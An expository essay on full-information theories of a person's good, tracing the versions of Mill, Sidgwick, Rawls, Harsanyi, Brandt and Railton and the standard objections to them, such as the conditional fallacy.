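# Full-information theories of a person's good: how to state them, the standard objections, and their use as a target for AI

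## What a full-information theory of welfare says and what it must achieve

According to a full-information theory of welfare, a person's good, meaning what makes her life go well for her, depends on what she would want if she knew all the relevant facts and made no errors in reasoning about them. The idea has roots in the work of John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick in the nineteenth century, and John Rawls, Richard Brandt, Peter Railton and others developed its modern forms in the second half of the twentieth. Welfare economists often use a similar theory, as Fumagalli (2025) notes in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*. They infer people's preferences from their choices and count people as better off when those preferences are satisfied.

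Philosophers call the subject of these theories welfare, well-being, prudential value or a person's good. Hawkins (2019), in *Internalism and Prudential Value*, describes it as the value people pursue when they look after their own interests and try to bring about for others when they want to benefit them. It differs from moral value, since a man who gives up his career to nurse a hostile parent may act admirably and have a worse life as a result. The theories also concern what is good for a person in itself, so money and medicine matter only for what they lead to.

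Subjective theories explain a person's good by her own attitudes. In an example from Pallies (2025), *A Hedonic Subjectivism*, having a cat is good for someone because he loves cats. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, stresses that for a subjectivist the right sort of desire grounds the truth about what is good for someone rather than merely accompanying it. Kelley (2021), in *The Welfare-Nihilist Arguments Against Judgment Subjectivism*, formulates the view as the claim that a thing is basically good for a person "if and only if, because, and to the extent that" she values it under the proper conditions.

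On objective theories, at least some things benefit people whatever their attitudes. According to the best-known kind, the objective-list theory, goods such as friendship, knowledge and achievement make a person's life better even if the person doesn't want them. Subjective and objective theories agree about most lives, since almost everyone wants friendship and knowledge. They disagree about the rare person who wants neither. Objectivists think she is missing something good. Heathwood (2014), in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, finds it at least as plausible that she is not.

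### Where actual wants go wrong

The simplest subjective theory based on desire is the actual-desire theory, on which what is good for you is getting what you actually want. In the standard version, a desire is fulfilled when the thing desired comes about, whether or not the person feels satisfied, and fulfilling a stronger desire brings a larger benefit. The theory respects people's own view of their lives, but it seems to give the wrong answer in some ordinary situations.

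Suppose a thirsty woman wants to drink what is in the glass in front of her because she thinks it is water, but it is poison. Drinking it would be terrible for her. (In a well-known version by the philosopher Bernard Williams, the glass holds petrol and the drinker expects gin.) A defender of actual desires can reply that we should count only what people want for its own sake. The woman wants the drink as a means to quenching her thirst, and it is a bad means. But this reply does not handle a case from Heathwood, in which a person badly wants a slice of cherry pie and does not know that he has developed a severe allergy to cherries. He wants to eat the pie for its own sake, yet it seems he would be better off without it.

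In the second case, from Sobel, a woman desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, but the two are incompatible and the marriage would be doomed and unsatisfying. She wants the marriage itself, and her mistake is about what living in it would be like rather than about the means to an end. According to Sobel, she in a sense wants the marriage she falsely imagines, not the one she would get.

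The last case runs the other way. A man has never tasted pineapple and has no desire to, though he would love it. The actual-desire theory gives him no benefit from eating it, because he has no desire for the pineapple to fulfil. This matters for how one repairs the theory. Someone who thinks only about poison and bad marriages might hope to manage by striking mistaken desires off the list, but here there is nothing to strike off. The theory has to count a desire that the man does not have. (One could answer that he wanted pleasant tastes all along and that pineapple is a means to them; some philosophers defend actual desires in this way, and Heathwood has his own defence for the pie.)

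### The formula, clause by clause

The full-information theorist's answer to all these cases is to change whose verdict counts, from the person as she is to the same person better informed. In its barest form:

> X is good for S if and only if S would want X when fully informed and reasoning without error.

*Good for S* means good in itself for S in particular. The formula does not cover whether X is morally good or good for anyone else.

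Under the "only if" half of the formula, the poison and the marriage are not good for the woman, because she would not want either once informed. Under the "if" half, the pineapple is good for the man now, because he would want it if he knew what it tasted like.

*S would want X* is a claim about a hypothetical situation that S may never be in, but its truth still depends on S's own psychology. If two people learn the same facts about life in a monastery, one may want that life while the other recoils from it, and the theory then gives a different answer for each. But a fully informed soldier might want to die so that his comrades live, and it would be odd to conclude that dying is good for him. Theorists since Mill have therefore allowed that only some of a person's informed wants bear on her welfare, though Sobel concedes that it has proved difficult to say exactly which ones.

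A *fully informed* person knows the facts about the world and about what each option would be like to live through. In Heathwood's statement of the view, the person knows and vividly appreciates all the non-evaluative facts. The appreciation must be vivid because a smoker can recite the mortality figures without being moved by them. The facts must be non-evaluative because if the woman's information included the fact that the marriage would be bad for her, the theory would be using the notion it is supposed to explain.

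*Reasoning without error* is a separate condition, since a person can have all the facts and fail to put them together. Someone may know that a glass holds methanol and that methanol blinds people, and still reach for the glass. Railton's version, quoted in Murphy (1999), requires freedom from "cognitive error or lapses of instrumental rationality", where the latter are mistakes in fitting means to ends. According to Voorhoeve, the philosopher Richard Arneson also requires a calm mood and clear thinking. Economists tend to state the condition as consistency. For example, a person who prefers one job to a second, and the second to a third, should also prefer the first to the third.

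As it stands, the formula only sorts things into good and not good, but a usable theory must also rank them. The ranking usually comes from the informed person's preferences between pairs of options, or from how strongly that person wants each thing.

### Two intuitions in one theory

Critics have produced clever counterexamples to full-information theories for decades, but the theories persist. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, attributes their persistence to two intuitions that they appear to satisfy at once. The motivational intuition is that a person's good is tied to what moves her. It is hard to believe that we benefit someone by giving her things that will never appeal to her. The epistemological intuition is that motivations formed with knowledge of the facts are a better guide than motivations formed in ignorance. As Rosati (1995) observes in *Full Information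 Accounts of the Good*, it is natural to think that we could assess our options well if only we had enough information about them all at the same time. The motivational intuition alone would lead to the actual-desire theory, and adding the epistemological one leads to a theory based on what a person would want if informed.

Loeb concludes that no single theory can do justice to both intuitions. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Goodness and Rational Desire* (2008), a set of lecture notes, illustrates his challenge with two versions of the theory. Brandt asks how a person would respond to the information that the science of her time makes available. This keeps the theory close to the actual person, but it seems arbitrary to leave out facts relevant to her good because nobody has discovered them yet or because she could not take them in. Railton consults the desires of a greatly improved version of her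 who can take in all the facts. But that version has powers she lacks, so it is less clear why she should care what that version wants. Robert Noggle, in *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good*, describes the same move as a slippery slope, because once a theorist starts correcting mistaken desires, it is hard to stop before reaching an ideal observer, whose desires may have lost their connection with the person.

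Small corrections to what a person knows do not seem to estrange her from her good. Sobel points out that it would be very strange for a visitor to ask the locals where to eat and then refuse their advice because any desires it gave him would be alien to him. So information as such does not cause estrangement, but the risk grows with the size of the improvement, and full information is a very large one.

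### Making something good, or showing that it is

The link between a person's good and her informed preferences can be understood in two ways. Suppose a woman is choosing between a job as a schoolteacher and a better-paid one in a bank, and that with full knowledge of both she would want the teaching job. On the constitutive reading, her informed preference makes teaching better for her. On the evidential reading, her preference is a sign that teaching is better for her, but something else makes it better, perhaps the enjoyment or the friendships it would bring.

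The two uses differ on whether she could be wrong about her own good. If her informed preference is only evidence of what is good for her, she could be. She might know exactly how much lonelier the teaching post would be and want it anyway, and an objectivist who gives great weight to friendship could conclude that she has misjudged her good. On the constitutive use, she can't have misjudged it, because there is no further fact for her to have missed. An economist who treats choices as a rough guide to welfare needs only the evidential use. Fumagalli describes such an account, on which preferences indicate welfare when people aim at their own benefit and judge it well.

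In the philosophy of welfare, a full-information theory makes the constitutive claim. The formula alone is not enough to express that claim, since an objectivist could accept it as a true correlation, so the theory also needs the "because" from Kelley's definition. Mill's procedure, in which people who know two pleasures decide which is better, can also be read either way. Sobel's earlier paper *Well-Being as the Object of Moral Consideration* (1998) argues for the constitutive reading on the ground that Mill introduces the procedure as a statement of what *makes* one pleasure more valuable than another.

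### Four tests

Most obviously, such a theory should give the right verdict in clear cases. It should not count the poison or the doomed marriage as good for someone, and it should count the pineapple as good to some degree. Other cases are less clear, such as Rawls's example of a man of great intellect whose aim in life is to count blades of grass. Many people feel that he is wasting his life, but some desire theorists reply that he is no worse off for wanting something unusual. A theory that implies that counting grass is good for him has not obviously failed.

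The theory should also give one definite answer where there ought to be one. It need not rank either of two equally pleasing desserts above the other, but we expect it to settle whether a person should have children or enter a convent, even if nobody can know the answer. Ignorance of the answer is a practical problem. Indeterminacy, where there is no single thing she would want if informed, is worse, because on the constitutive use there is then no fact about which life is better for her. Some theorists accept such gaps. The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel, whose approach Fumagalli discusses, count one option as better than another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. If her choices shift with features of the setting that do not bear on her welfare, Bernheim and Rangel leave open which option is better unless they can show that she made a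 mistake.

The theory must also avoid any hidden appeal to "good", which is easy to make by accident. In the grass-counter case, a theorist may feel sure that a fully informed man would give up counting grass, but it is hard to see which fact would make him stop. Heathwood reports a suspicion that theorists who make such claims are quietly assuming that the procedure removes desires for things it is not good to get. If so, they have abandoned the desire theory, since something other than desire determines what is good. The economists Ben McQuillin and Robert Sugden go further and hold that "complete information" is itself an inescapably normative idea. If they are right, calling someone "fully informed" already involves a judgement about what ought to count.

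The last test is that what is good for someone must be something she could care about. Philosophers call this the resonance requirement, or internalism about a person's good. Railton wrote that it would be "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good" to suppose that it might fail in any way to engage him, at least if he were rational and aware. Hawkins illustrates the idea's appeal with Samia, a newspaper writer. Writing gives her no pleasure and leaves her depressed and drained, and she values it only for the pay. It is therefore very hard to believe people who say that writing is good for her in itself.

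The strength of the requirement depends on its wording. Railton's version includes the qualification "if he were rational and aware", and the bare formula meets it almost automatically, since it counts as good only what the informed person wants. Hawkins's version is stronger. When a person already has some good and is aware of it, she must respond to it positively as she actually is, or have a continuing positive engagement with it. The bare formula can fail this condition, because an informed Samia might want the writing life while the actual Samia still gets nothing from it. *The new internalism about prudential value* proposes counting negative attitudes too, because a person can want something and still be alienated from it by a stronger dislike. Hawkins admits that philosophers' intuitions about internalism itself differ, and an objectivist can simply reject it. A full-information theorist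 who did so would give up one of the main reasons for starting from desire at all, the thought that a person's good must engage her.

### What the author of a theory has to decide

The bare formula leaves most of the theory unspecified, and Murphy notes how much its defenders differ once they fill it in. A defender has to specify the procedure that improves the person, including whether the information covers all the facts, as Sidgwick and Railton hold, or only established ones, as Brandt holds. She has to choose between what the informed self would want for itself and what it would want the actual self to want, which is Railton's formula, and then explain why the informed self still has authority about the actual person's good. If the information includes what each life is like from the inside, she must explain how one mind could take it in, and in what order, in what form and when. She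 also needs a rule for knowledge that might corrupt a person or kill harmless desires, and a reason for consulting improved desires that does not rest on a prior view about which things are good. She may also decide that full information is too demanding, and require only a modest amount or return to the desires people actually have.

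## Choosing the procedure: Mill, Sidgwick, Rawls, Harsanyi and Brandt

Anyone proposing a full-information theory must specify what has to happen to a person's desires before they count towards her good. In the 1860s, John Stuart Mill required people to have experienced the things they compare. Henry Sidgwick replaced experience with foresight and imagination, and in the twentieth century John Rawls, the economist John Harsanyi and Richard Brandt each added their own conditions. These versions differ in how much they require of the person and in whether they are meant to explain what the word "good" means.

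### Mill's competent judges

Mill thought that pleasure was the only thing good in itself, but that pleasures differed in quality as well as amount. He therefore needed a way to compare the quality of two pleasures. In "What Utilitarianism Is", the second chapter of *Utilitarianism*, he turns to people who have experienced both. If all or almost all of them decidedly prefer one, and not because they feel morally obliged to, that pleasure is the more desirable. If they would keep it even though it brings more discontent, and would not give it up for any quantity of the other, it is better in quality.

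Mill's test covers only pleasures and requires little of the judges beyond experience. They don't have to foresee consequences or reason especially well. Mill also consults a group, so a woman with unusual tastes could be outvoted about her own pleasures. Later theorists dropped the vote. Sobel restates the root idea in terms of which option the person herself prefers, moral considerations aside, when she is fully acquainted with both.

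The test is harder to apply to things that nobody can try in advance. A diner can taste two desserts before choosing one, but a twenty-year-old deciding whether to become a nun or a mother cannot first live thirty years as each. A theory about whole lives therefore needs some substitute for having lived them.

### Sidgwick's foreseen and imagined consequences

Sidgwick, in *The Methods of Ethics*, starts from Thomas Hobbes's claim that a man calls good whatever he desires, and then corrects it. He considers only what someone desires for its own sake and for himself, which excludes things wanted only as means and benevolent wishes for others. But people often want what they know is bad for them, such as champagne that is sure to disagree with them. Sidgwick argues that the drinker foresees the discomfort but does not feel it in advance, so the thought of it does too little to weaken his desire.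 Most later full-information theories include some condition of vividness or imagination because a person can know a fact without being moved by it.

Sidgwick also points out that things we want may disappoint us when we get them, so desiring something shows only that it seems good. And a prudent man learns to suppress his desires for things he cannot get by trying, like fine weather or perfect health, without thinking them any less good, so the strength of his actual desires is a poor measure of value. Sidgwick concludes that the desirable is what a person would desire if he judged it attainable and had "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual" of what having it would be like.

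This formula handles goods one at a time. The champagne might taste exactly as the man imagined and still be a bad choice because of how he feels the next morning. For a person's good on the whole, Sidgwick first considers what the person would desire and seek if he could foreknow and fully imagine all the consequences of seeking it. Sidgwick finds this insufficient, because some conduct changes what people want. A man may sink into a way of life that removes his wish for anything better and live "till death the life of a contented pig". The fact that he never regrets it does not prove that he chose well.

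In his final formula, Sidgwick therefore defines a man's future good on the whole as what he would *now* desire and seek if he accurately foresaw, and adequately realised in imagination, all the consequences of every course open to him. The man compares the pig's life with the others he could lead, judging by the desires he has before it changes him. This helps only someone whose desires are still sound, since a man who has already lived that way for years would judge by the desires it gave him.

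Later philosophers treat this formula as the classic statement of the theory, but Sidgwick had doubts about it. He found it too elaborate to be what people commonly mean by a man's "good on the whole", though he admitted that it gave the phrase an acceptable and more precise sense. He also noted that it relies only on facts, actual or hypothetical, and needs no separate judgement of value. But when a calm desire for my good conflicts with a passing impulse, common sense treats the calm desire as having authority, as though reason required me to follow it, and a forecast of what I would want has no such authority. Sidgwick preferred to say that my ultimate good is what I would desire if my desires were "in harmony with reason" and I had only my own existence to consider. In a later chapter, he describes ultimate good as desirable consciousness and asks whether that is the same as happiness.

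Sidgwick's preferred version adds little to the formula if "in harmony with reason" only means consistent and well informed. But if it means that reason itself counts for some desires and against others, then reason partly determines what is good for a person, and the view is no longer purely a desire theory.

### Rawls's plan of life

In *A Theory of Justice*, first published in 1971, Rawls (1999) adopted Sidgwick's formula without the reservation and applied it to whole plans of life. On his view, the plan that is rational for a person determines his good. Such a plan is a hierarchy of aims whose details he fills in as he learns more about his circumstances and wants.

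For Rawls, a plan has to pass two stages. The first applies principles of rational choice. One is to use as few resources as possible to achieve a given aim. Another, which he calls inclusiveness, is to prefer a plan that achieves everything a rival plan does and more. If a traveller can do everything in Paris that he wants to do in Rome, and more, he should go to Paris. A third is to prefer the plan more likely to succeed when the aims are roughly the same.

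These principles rarely settle which career to choose, because most careers serve different aims. They leave what Rawls calls a maximal class of plans, each better than any plan outside the class but neither better nor worse than the others in it. In the second stage, the person chooses from this class with "deliberative rationality". He knows all the relevant facts, imagines what living out each plan would be like, makes no errors of calculation and has no misconceptions about what he really wants. The plan he would choose under these conditions is the objectively rational one for him, and it determines his real good.

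Rawls does not expect anyone to deliberate with full information. A person who does his best with limited information follows a "subjectively rational" plan, and he is not at fault if it turns out badly. He can also rationally stop deliberating when the likely benefit of further thought is not worth the time and effort. Full information is thus a standard for what is good for a person, and he can reasonably use a much simpler method to make decisions.

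A critic could question some of the account's assumptions. Rawls supposes, for simplicity, that there is exactly one plan the person would choose. If there were several, the second stage would leave his good partly unsettled. Over a lifetime, inclusiveness favours plans that develop wider interests, but someone could object that he misses nothing by never acquiring them. Part of Rawls's answer is his Aristotelian Principle, that people enjoy exercising their abilities, and enjoy it more as the abilities become more developed or complex. But this is a generalisation about human psychology, and Rawls's own example of a man whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass looks like an exception to it.

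Rawls offers his definition of "good" as a guide to constructing "substitute expressions" for what, on reflection, we want to say. He does not claim to have discovered the word's meaning. He also credits Brandt with a way of criticising desires by their history. A desire may come from excessive generalisation, an accidental association or an overreaction to earlier deprivation. Rawls treats this criticism only as an aid to deliberation. Learning where a desire came from may weaken it, but if a desire with an unfortunate history still fits well into a rational plan, he counts it as perfectly rational.

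### Harsanyi and the appeal to economists and utilitarians

Economists reached a similar theory by a different route. According to Harsanyi, in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, nineteenth-century economists such as William Stanley Jevons took utility to measure a person's happiness. Heathwood describes an intermediate view held by A. C. Pigou, who still believed that welfare consists of states of consciousness but proposed to measure it in money, through people's desires and aversions. Later economists stopped referring to states of consciousness and used only preferences. A similar change took place in decision theory, where the philosopher Frank Ramsey stipulated in 1926 that he would call the things a person ultimately desires "goods".

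Harsanyi gives two reasons why economists welcomed the change. It freed them from an outdated psychology on which people seek only pleasure and the absence of pain. It also let them study something observable, since people reveal their preferences in choices that others can see, while we know about happiness through introspection. He also argues that people want things other than happiness. Parents who make sacrifices for their children do so mainly to make the children happy, not for their own satisfaction. People also want real love and success, and would not settle for an illusion of them that felt exactly the same.

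But choices can be mistaken. In one of Harsanyi's examples, Ron has pneumonia and prefers medicine B to medicine A, although A is the best treatment and B would be quite ineffective. An economist who judged Ron's welfare by his choice would wrongly conclude that he is better off with B. For welfare economics and ethics, Harsanyi therefore defines a person's utility by his informed preferences, the ones he would have if he had all the relevant information and made full use of it.

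Harsanyi had earlier called these a person's "true" preferences and had set more specific conditions. The person had to know all the relevant facts, reason with the greatest possible care and be in the state of mind most conducive to rational choice. The last condition deals with strong emotions that interfere with sensible choice, but it is vaguer than the others. A grieving man and a calm man may assess the same job offer differently, and it is not obvious that the calm man's assessment is always better. Harsanyi later added that preferences must be genuine, which rules out a compulsive hand-washer's preference for washing again and tastes that people talk themselves into because they seem sophisticated.

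The approach also solved a problem for utilitarians, who need to know how well off each person is to compare how policies affect everyone. Measuring only pleasure ignores people who care more about other things, and counting actual preferences gives weight to Ron's mistake. Using informed preferences lets utilitarians call some wants mistaken without relying on their own view of what is worth wanting.

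Harsanyi illustrates this with Peter, a young man who could become a mathematician or a historian and chooses history. An observer might rightly say that Peter has misjudged his abilities or his chances of finding a job, and has therefore chosen against his own informed preferences. But if Peter has no desire to choose his career by the intrinsic value of the work, Harsanyi thinks it is inappropriate to tell him that he chose wrongly because mathematics is more valuable. He thinks imposing such a standard on a competent adult would be morally unacceptable, and he doubts that anyone could give a rational argument for it.

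The philosopher Thomas Scanlon disagreed, holding that people want things like friendship because they understand that these things are good for them. Harsanyi replied that friendship would have no intrinsic value for solitary creatures who could not enjoy company, even if they understood its practical uses. But an objectivist can accept this and still say that friendship is good for creatures with a social nature, whether or not a particular one of them wants it. The example shows that a creature's good depends on what it is like, but this is not enough to establish Harsanyi's view.

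Harsanyi excludes sadistic, envious and malicious preferences from social utility, even if they would survive full information. He also holds that a claim about someone's informed preferences is not usually enough to justify coercing them. He writes that no one has the right to forcibly stop an alcoholic from drinking, though no one has to buy him another drink.

However, the move to informed preferences gives up much of what had attracted economists to preferences. People's actions reveal their actual preferences, but informed preferences are what Harsanyi calls "theoretical constructs". An observer has to infer them, for example by asking whether one option is better than another by the person's own standards, or by looking at what knowledgeable people want. The observer must also rely on her own best information, which may be wrong. People who try to work out their own informed preferences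 will use the same information that shaped their actual ones, so they will find no difference. Ron, for example, cannot see the mistake his doctor sees until somebody tells him something new.

### Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy

So far, the person's desires are supposed to change once the facts are in, but nobody has explained in detail how. Brandt tried to do so in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), using the psychology of learning. He called his procedure cognitive psychotherapy. Sennett points out in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires* that the name is a little misleading, because Brandt kept only the parts of real therapies that confront a patient with facts and logic.

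The procedure applies to intrinsic desires, meaning those that persist when the person puts aside all thoughts about the object's probable consequences. Facts obviously affect desires for means, since people stop wanting a medicine once they learn that it does not work. Brandt makes the more ambitious claim that facts can also change what people want for its own sake.

The person then gathers the relevant facts that the science of her time has established. A smoker who lived before anyone had connected smoking with cancer could not have considered that link when examining his desire to smoke. In his summary of the procedure, Harsanyi mentions the likely consequences of satisfying or not satisfying the desire as relevant facts.

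Next, she represents this information to herself repeatedly, in an ideally vivid way and at an appropriate time. Velleman (1988) objects to this definition because the same facts can be vivid in more than one form. Brandt excludes any influence from another person's prestige, evaluative language, rewards or punishments, and artificially induced states such as relaxation. According to Sennett, Brandt excludes these because each could bring in somebody's values. If a therapist told her that no sensible person would want such a thing, her desire might change because of the therapist's authority and not the facts.

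Repetition matters because of how people acquire many of their desires. Adrian Piper, in *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, a chapter of *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, describes the main targets of Brandt's procedure as idiosyncratic associations from childhood. A child experiences two things together and comes to feel about one as he feels about the other. The feeling then spreads to things that resemble them, which psychologists call stimulus generalisation. Hearing the facts once may not break such an association. But each time the person vividly pictures the thing as it is, without the experience that first came with it, the association should weaken a little. With enough repetition it may disappear, and the desire or aversion that depended on it should go too.

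Rawls credits Brandt with identifying excessive generalisation as a fault, and an example from Harsanyi shows how the procedure would treat it. Suppose a man had a bad teacher as a boy and now dislikes a new colleague who has the same accent. The aversion is intrinsic, because he does not expect the colleague to harm him and would avoid him even if nothing came of it. The relevant facts are that the colleague is a different person, that many kind people have the same accent and that the accent had nothing to do with the teacher's behaviour. The man knows all this but has never thought about it while feeling the dislike. He now does so repeatedly, picturing the voice together with how the colleague actually behaves. If Brandt is right about the psychology, the accent will gradually stop reminding him of the teacher, and the aversion will fade without anyone having to tell him that it is unfair.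 Brandt would then call the aversion irrational.

Brandt classifies every desire as either rational or irrational. A desire is rational if it would survive this procedure or if the procedure would produce it, and irrational if it would not survive. He accepts the surprising consequence that a desire is rational if it was learned so firmly in early life that nothing can extinguish it. Sennett objects that this makes rational the cravings of a compulsive eater and of an alcoholic who keeps drinking after losing his job and his family. He suggests that it may be more natural to call a desire rational only if facts would create or strengthen it, and to call a desire that facts cannot affect non-rational.

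Harsanyi makes a related complaint, using the example of a drug addict who judges, after careful thought, that he would be much better off without his habit, but whose habit survives cognitive psychotherapy. Harsanyi sees no reason why the outcome of a psychological procedure that the addict cannot control should outweigh his own judgement. Brandt could reply that "rational" here means only that no available fact would remove the desire, and that the addict's wish to be free of the drug may also survive and may be the stronger of the two. That would make it less strange to call the craving rational. But if the craving were stronger, a theory that used surviving desires to settle what was good for the addict would still imply that he was better off taking the drug.

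Piper points out that the choice between a constitutive and an evidential reading arises here too. Surviving the procedure might make a desire rational, or only show that it was already rational. Brandt's definition fits the constitutive reading, so the cravings that survive the procedure are a problem for him. On the evidential reading, an addict's craving could survive by accident and still be irrational, but Brandt would then need a further account of what makes a desire rational. Piper thinks Brandt has found a way to tell psychologically healthy desires from unhealthy ones, not rational desires from irrational ones.

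Brandt says that a desire is irrational only to the extent that repeated self-stimulation "would actually diminish it", and he hopes this keeps the test close to reality. Piper objects that "would" already makes the test hypothetical, so "actually" adds nothing. If Brandt had written "will", we would have to try the procedure on each desire and wait for the result, and he could not claim in advance that benevolent desires are rational, as his moral theory requires. Sidgwick and Rawls also rely on hypothetical claims, so the problem is not unique to Brandt, but it means that the psychology of learning gives his theory less of an experimental basis than it first seems to.

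### Defining "good" or replacing it

Brandt proposed replacing "good" with "rationally desired". He claimed that we can use the new term to make every identifiable point that philosophers have used "good" to make, and some points that we can't make with "good". Sennett suspects that this is true only because of how Brandt would choose which points count as identifiable. If a point is "identifiable" only when we can state it in purely descriptive language, then of course we can express every identifiable point in descriptive language.

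| Version | Information required | Reasoning required | Experience or vividness | Defines or replaces "good" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mill | Acquaintance with both pleasures | None specified, but feelings of moral obligation do not count | Actual experience of both | Explains what makes one pleasure better than another |
| Sidgwick | All consequences of every course open to the person | None in the formula, though he prefers desires "in harmony with reason" | Adequate realisation in imagination | Interprets "my good on the whole", with reservations |
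| Rawls | All relevant facts | Principles of rational choice and no errors of calculation | A review of what carrying out each plan would be like | Replaces it with a substitute expression |
| Harsanyi | All relevant facts | The greatest possible care, in a suitable state of mind | Not a separate condition | Defines a person's utility and true interests |
| Brandt | Available facts relevant to the desire | Logic, but no weighing of options | Repeated and ideally vivid representation | Replaces it with "rationally desired" |

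The last column affects how critics can attack the theory. If "good for her" meant "what she would want if informed", a friend would be misusing words by asking whether something the woman would want with full information might still be bad for her. Yet the friend's question seems to make sense. Rawls and Brandt avoid this problem because they do not claim to report what "good" means. But they have to show that their substitutes are worth adopting, and critics can reject a substitute that leaves out something they wanted to say. None of the five separates what the informed person would want for herself from what she would want for her actual, less informed self. Railton built this distinction into his own formula, which Loeb quotes.

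## Choosing whose wants count: what the informed self wants for itself or for you

Suppose a woman wants to see a film this evening but does not know when it starts. It would be good for her to look up the times. But if she were fully informed, she would already know them and have no desire to look them up, so the bare formula implies that looking them up is not good for her. The example comes from a post on the online forum LessWrong, co-written by crazy88.

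The problem also affects things people want for their own sake, so it isn't enough to reply that the formula concerns only what is good in itself and that looking up film times is a means to something else. A reader of a detective novel enjoys working out who the murderer is, and that pleasure seems good in itself for the reader. Someone who knew all the facts would already know the answer, so they could not work it out and would have no wish to try.

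The bare formula explains a fact about a person's actual situation by what she would want in a hypothetical one. This goes wrong when the hypothetical change removes the need in question. The woman needs the film times because she doesn't know them, but her idealised self already does. A doctor would make the same mistake by prescribing only what a patient would take if she were perfectly healthy. Philosophers call this mistake the conditional fallacy, a name Egonsson (2006) credits to Robert Shope, who used it for a similar problem in 1978.

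Idealisation can also add wants that make sense only for someone informed. A person who had tasted hundreds of fine wines might come to want an expensive bottle, but it would be wasted on her actual self, who could barely taste the difference. In an example from Egonsson, a parent is choosing a record for a daughter who likes hard rock. The parent believes classical music would give her deeper experiences if she gave it a chance, but knows she will never agree to the training that would show her this. If her informed preference counts, the parent should apparently buy the classical record, even though the daughter will not have had the training.

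### Railton's repair

Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, keeps the informed self but changes what we ask it. He imagines an actual person, A, with unlimited powers of thought and imagination and full knowledge of his own body, mind, circumstances and history, and of the laws that govern them. This idealized version of A, called A+, also makes no mistakes in choosing means to his ends. We then ask A+ what he would want himself to desire, or more broadly to pursue, if he were in A's actual position.

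Railton explains in a footnote why he does not ask what A+ wants for himself. A+ presumably wants no more information, because he knows there is none left to get. But he might still want himself to want more knowledge if he were in his less informed self's place. Similarly, the fully informed filmgoer doesn't need to look up the film times, but she would want herself to do so if she were in the actual woman's position.

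Railton's main example is Lonnie, a traveller in a foreign country who feels miserable and craves a tall glass of milk, because it is familiar and he wants to settle his stomach. He is homesick, but he is also dehydrated, which travellers often cannot tell from how they feel. Milk is hard to digest, so it would upset his stomach further and worsen his dehydration. Lonnie-Plus, his fully informed self, knows this. He also knows that plenty of clear fluids would quickly make Lonnie feel better and even ease his homesickness, and that Lonnie would find them unappealing. Lonnie-Plus might therefore want himself, if he were in Lonnie's place, to want clear fluids instead of milk, or at least to drink them. If so, clear fluids are good for Lonnie, even though he craves milk.

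Railton holds that the fluids are good for Lonnie because of facts about his constitution and circumstances, including his tastes and his ability to acquire new ones, and not because of Lonnie-Plus's wish. The same facts explain why Lonnie-Plus would wish as he does. Railton compares this to radioactive decay. A perfectly informed person might judge that a sample of uranium has a one in five chance of decaying at a certain rate, but the chance is one in five because of the laws of physics and the state of the sample, not because of anyone's judgement. A critic could ask why the theory then needs A+ at all. Railton could answer that A+'s wishes show which of the countless facts about Lonnie bear on his good.

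Railton also wants this account of a person's good to explain how people's lives go. Tad, another traveller in the same state, wants clear fluids, drinks them and perks up, while Lonnie stays listless. Both men did what they wanted, but Tad's wants fitted his interests better. Lonnie can still learn by trial and error. He drinks the milk and feels much worse. Then he sees a sign for 7-Up, which is familiar, drinks several bottles and wakes up the next morning feeling much better. After more trips like this, he comes to want clear drinks when he is ill abroad, perhaps without knowing why. Railton thinks this kind of learning ordinarily makes people better judges of their own interests than others are. But he admits that the process is unreliable, and that people often live a normal life without recognising some of their most fundamental interests.

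Lonnie is an easy case, because he already wants to feel better and Lonnie-Plus only has to correct a mistake about the means. It is harder to know what A+ would say when A+ and A have different ends. Railton concedes that A+ may be psychologically unable to set aside the desires he has in his own circumstances when he considers what he would want in A's. Railton treats this as a measurement problem, much as asking people about their preferences tends to change the answers they give.

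### What standard does the informed self use?

Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well Being, and Reasonable Desires*, thinks the difficulty is more basic. The informed self has to start from what it wants for itself and adjust this to fit the actual self's situation, and Railton gives it no standard for making the adjustment. (Rosati has a separate doubt, about whether the actual person must accept the informed self's authority.)

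Instrumental rationality only helps the informed self achieve its own goals, so it does not supply the standard. If John wants his neighbour to clean their shared path more often, we learn about John's goals but nothing about what is good for the neighbour. Similarly, if a man's informed self wanted a life of leisure for itself and one of hard work for him, we would not conclude that hard work was good for him, but would suspect the informed self of perversely wanting him to suffer.

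Fixing this by requiring the informed self to be benevolent would make the theory circular, because being benevolent towards someone means aiming to promote her well-being, which the theory is supposed to define. The wine case suggests another rule, that the informed self should want for the actual self whatever it wants for itself, except things the actual self would not enjoy. Shemmer rejects this too, because he thinks a desire theory is supposed to explain both pleasure and well-being, and so cannot start from pleasure.

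Railton's wording gives him a partial answer. Unlike John with his neighbour, A+ considers what he would want if he were in A's place himself, so he needs only the ordinary concern people have for their own futures. But if this concern is a desire for one's own life to go well, the theory again relies on the notion it was meant to define. If it is whatever A+ happens to want for himself in A's place, it could include the perverse desire for hard work.

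Shemmer tests four ways of reading Railton's formula against three requirements. The informed self's wishes must be reasonable, and there must be a definite answer about what they are. They must also respect the actual self's autonomy, at least in the minimal sense that someone the actual self has reason to trust could see the justification for them. In Shemmer's main example, a man is about to drink bitter lemonade, which he dislikes, because he thinks it is gin.

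Read literally, the formula requires only that the man's informed self want him to want not to drink. But the man believes that the glass contains gin, so he would have to acquire a desire that had nothing to do with his beliefs or plans. Shemmer thinks it would be crazy to want this to happen to someone, except in extreme cases where keeping the old desire would be even worse. In most cases, then, the informed self could reasonably want for the man only what he already wants, and the theory would hardly improve on the actual-desire theory. One could object that the change of desire never has to happen, because the informed self's wish only describes what is good for the man. Shemmer replies that the wish is supposed to determine what is good for him, not describe it. Railton allows A+ to want an action instead of a new desire, but it would be almost as strange for the man to put down his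 drink for no reason he could see.

On another reading, the informed self imagines the man knowing everything it knows. His change of desire then makes sense, because he knows what is in the glass. But the two selves are now effectively identical, so the same things are good for both, and Railton's formula was designed to distinguish them. Shemmer therefore rejects this reading. The reading also brings back the problem of the film times, since a filmgoer who knows everything doesn't need to look them up.

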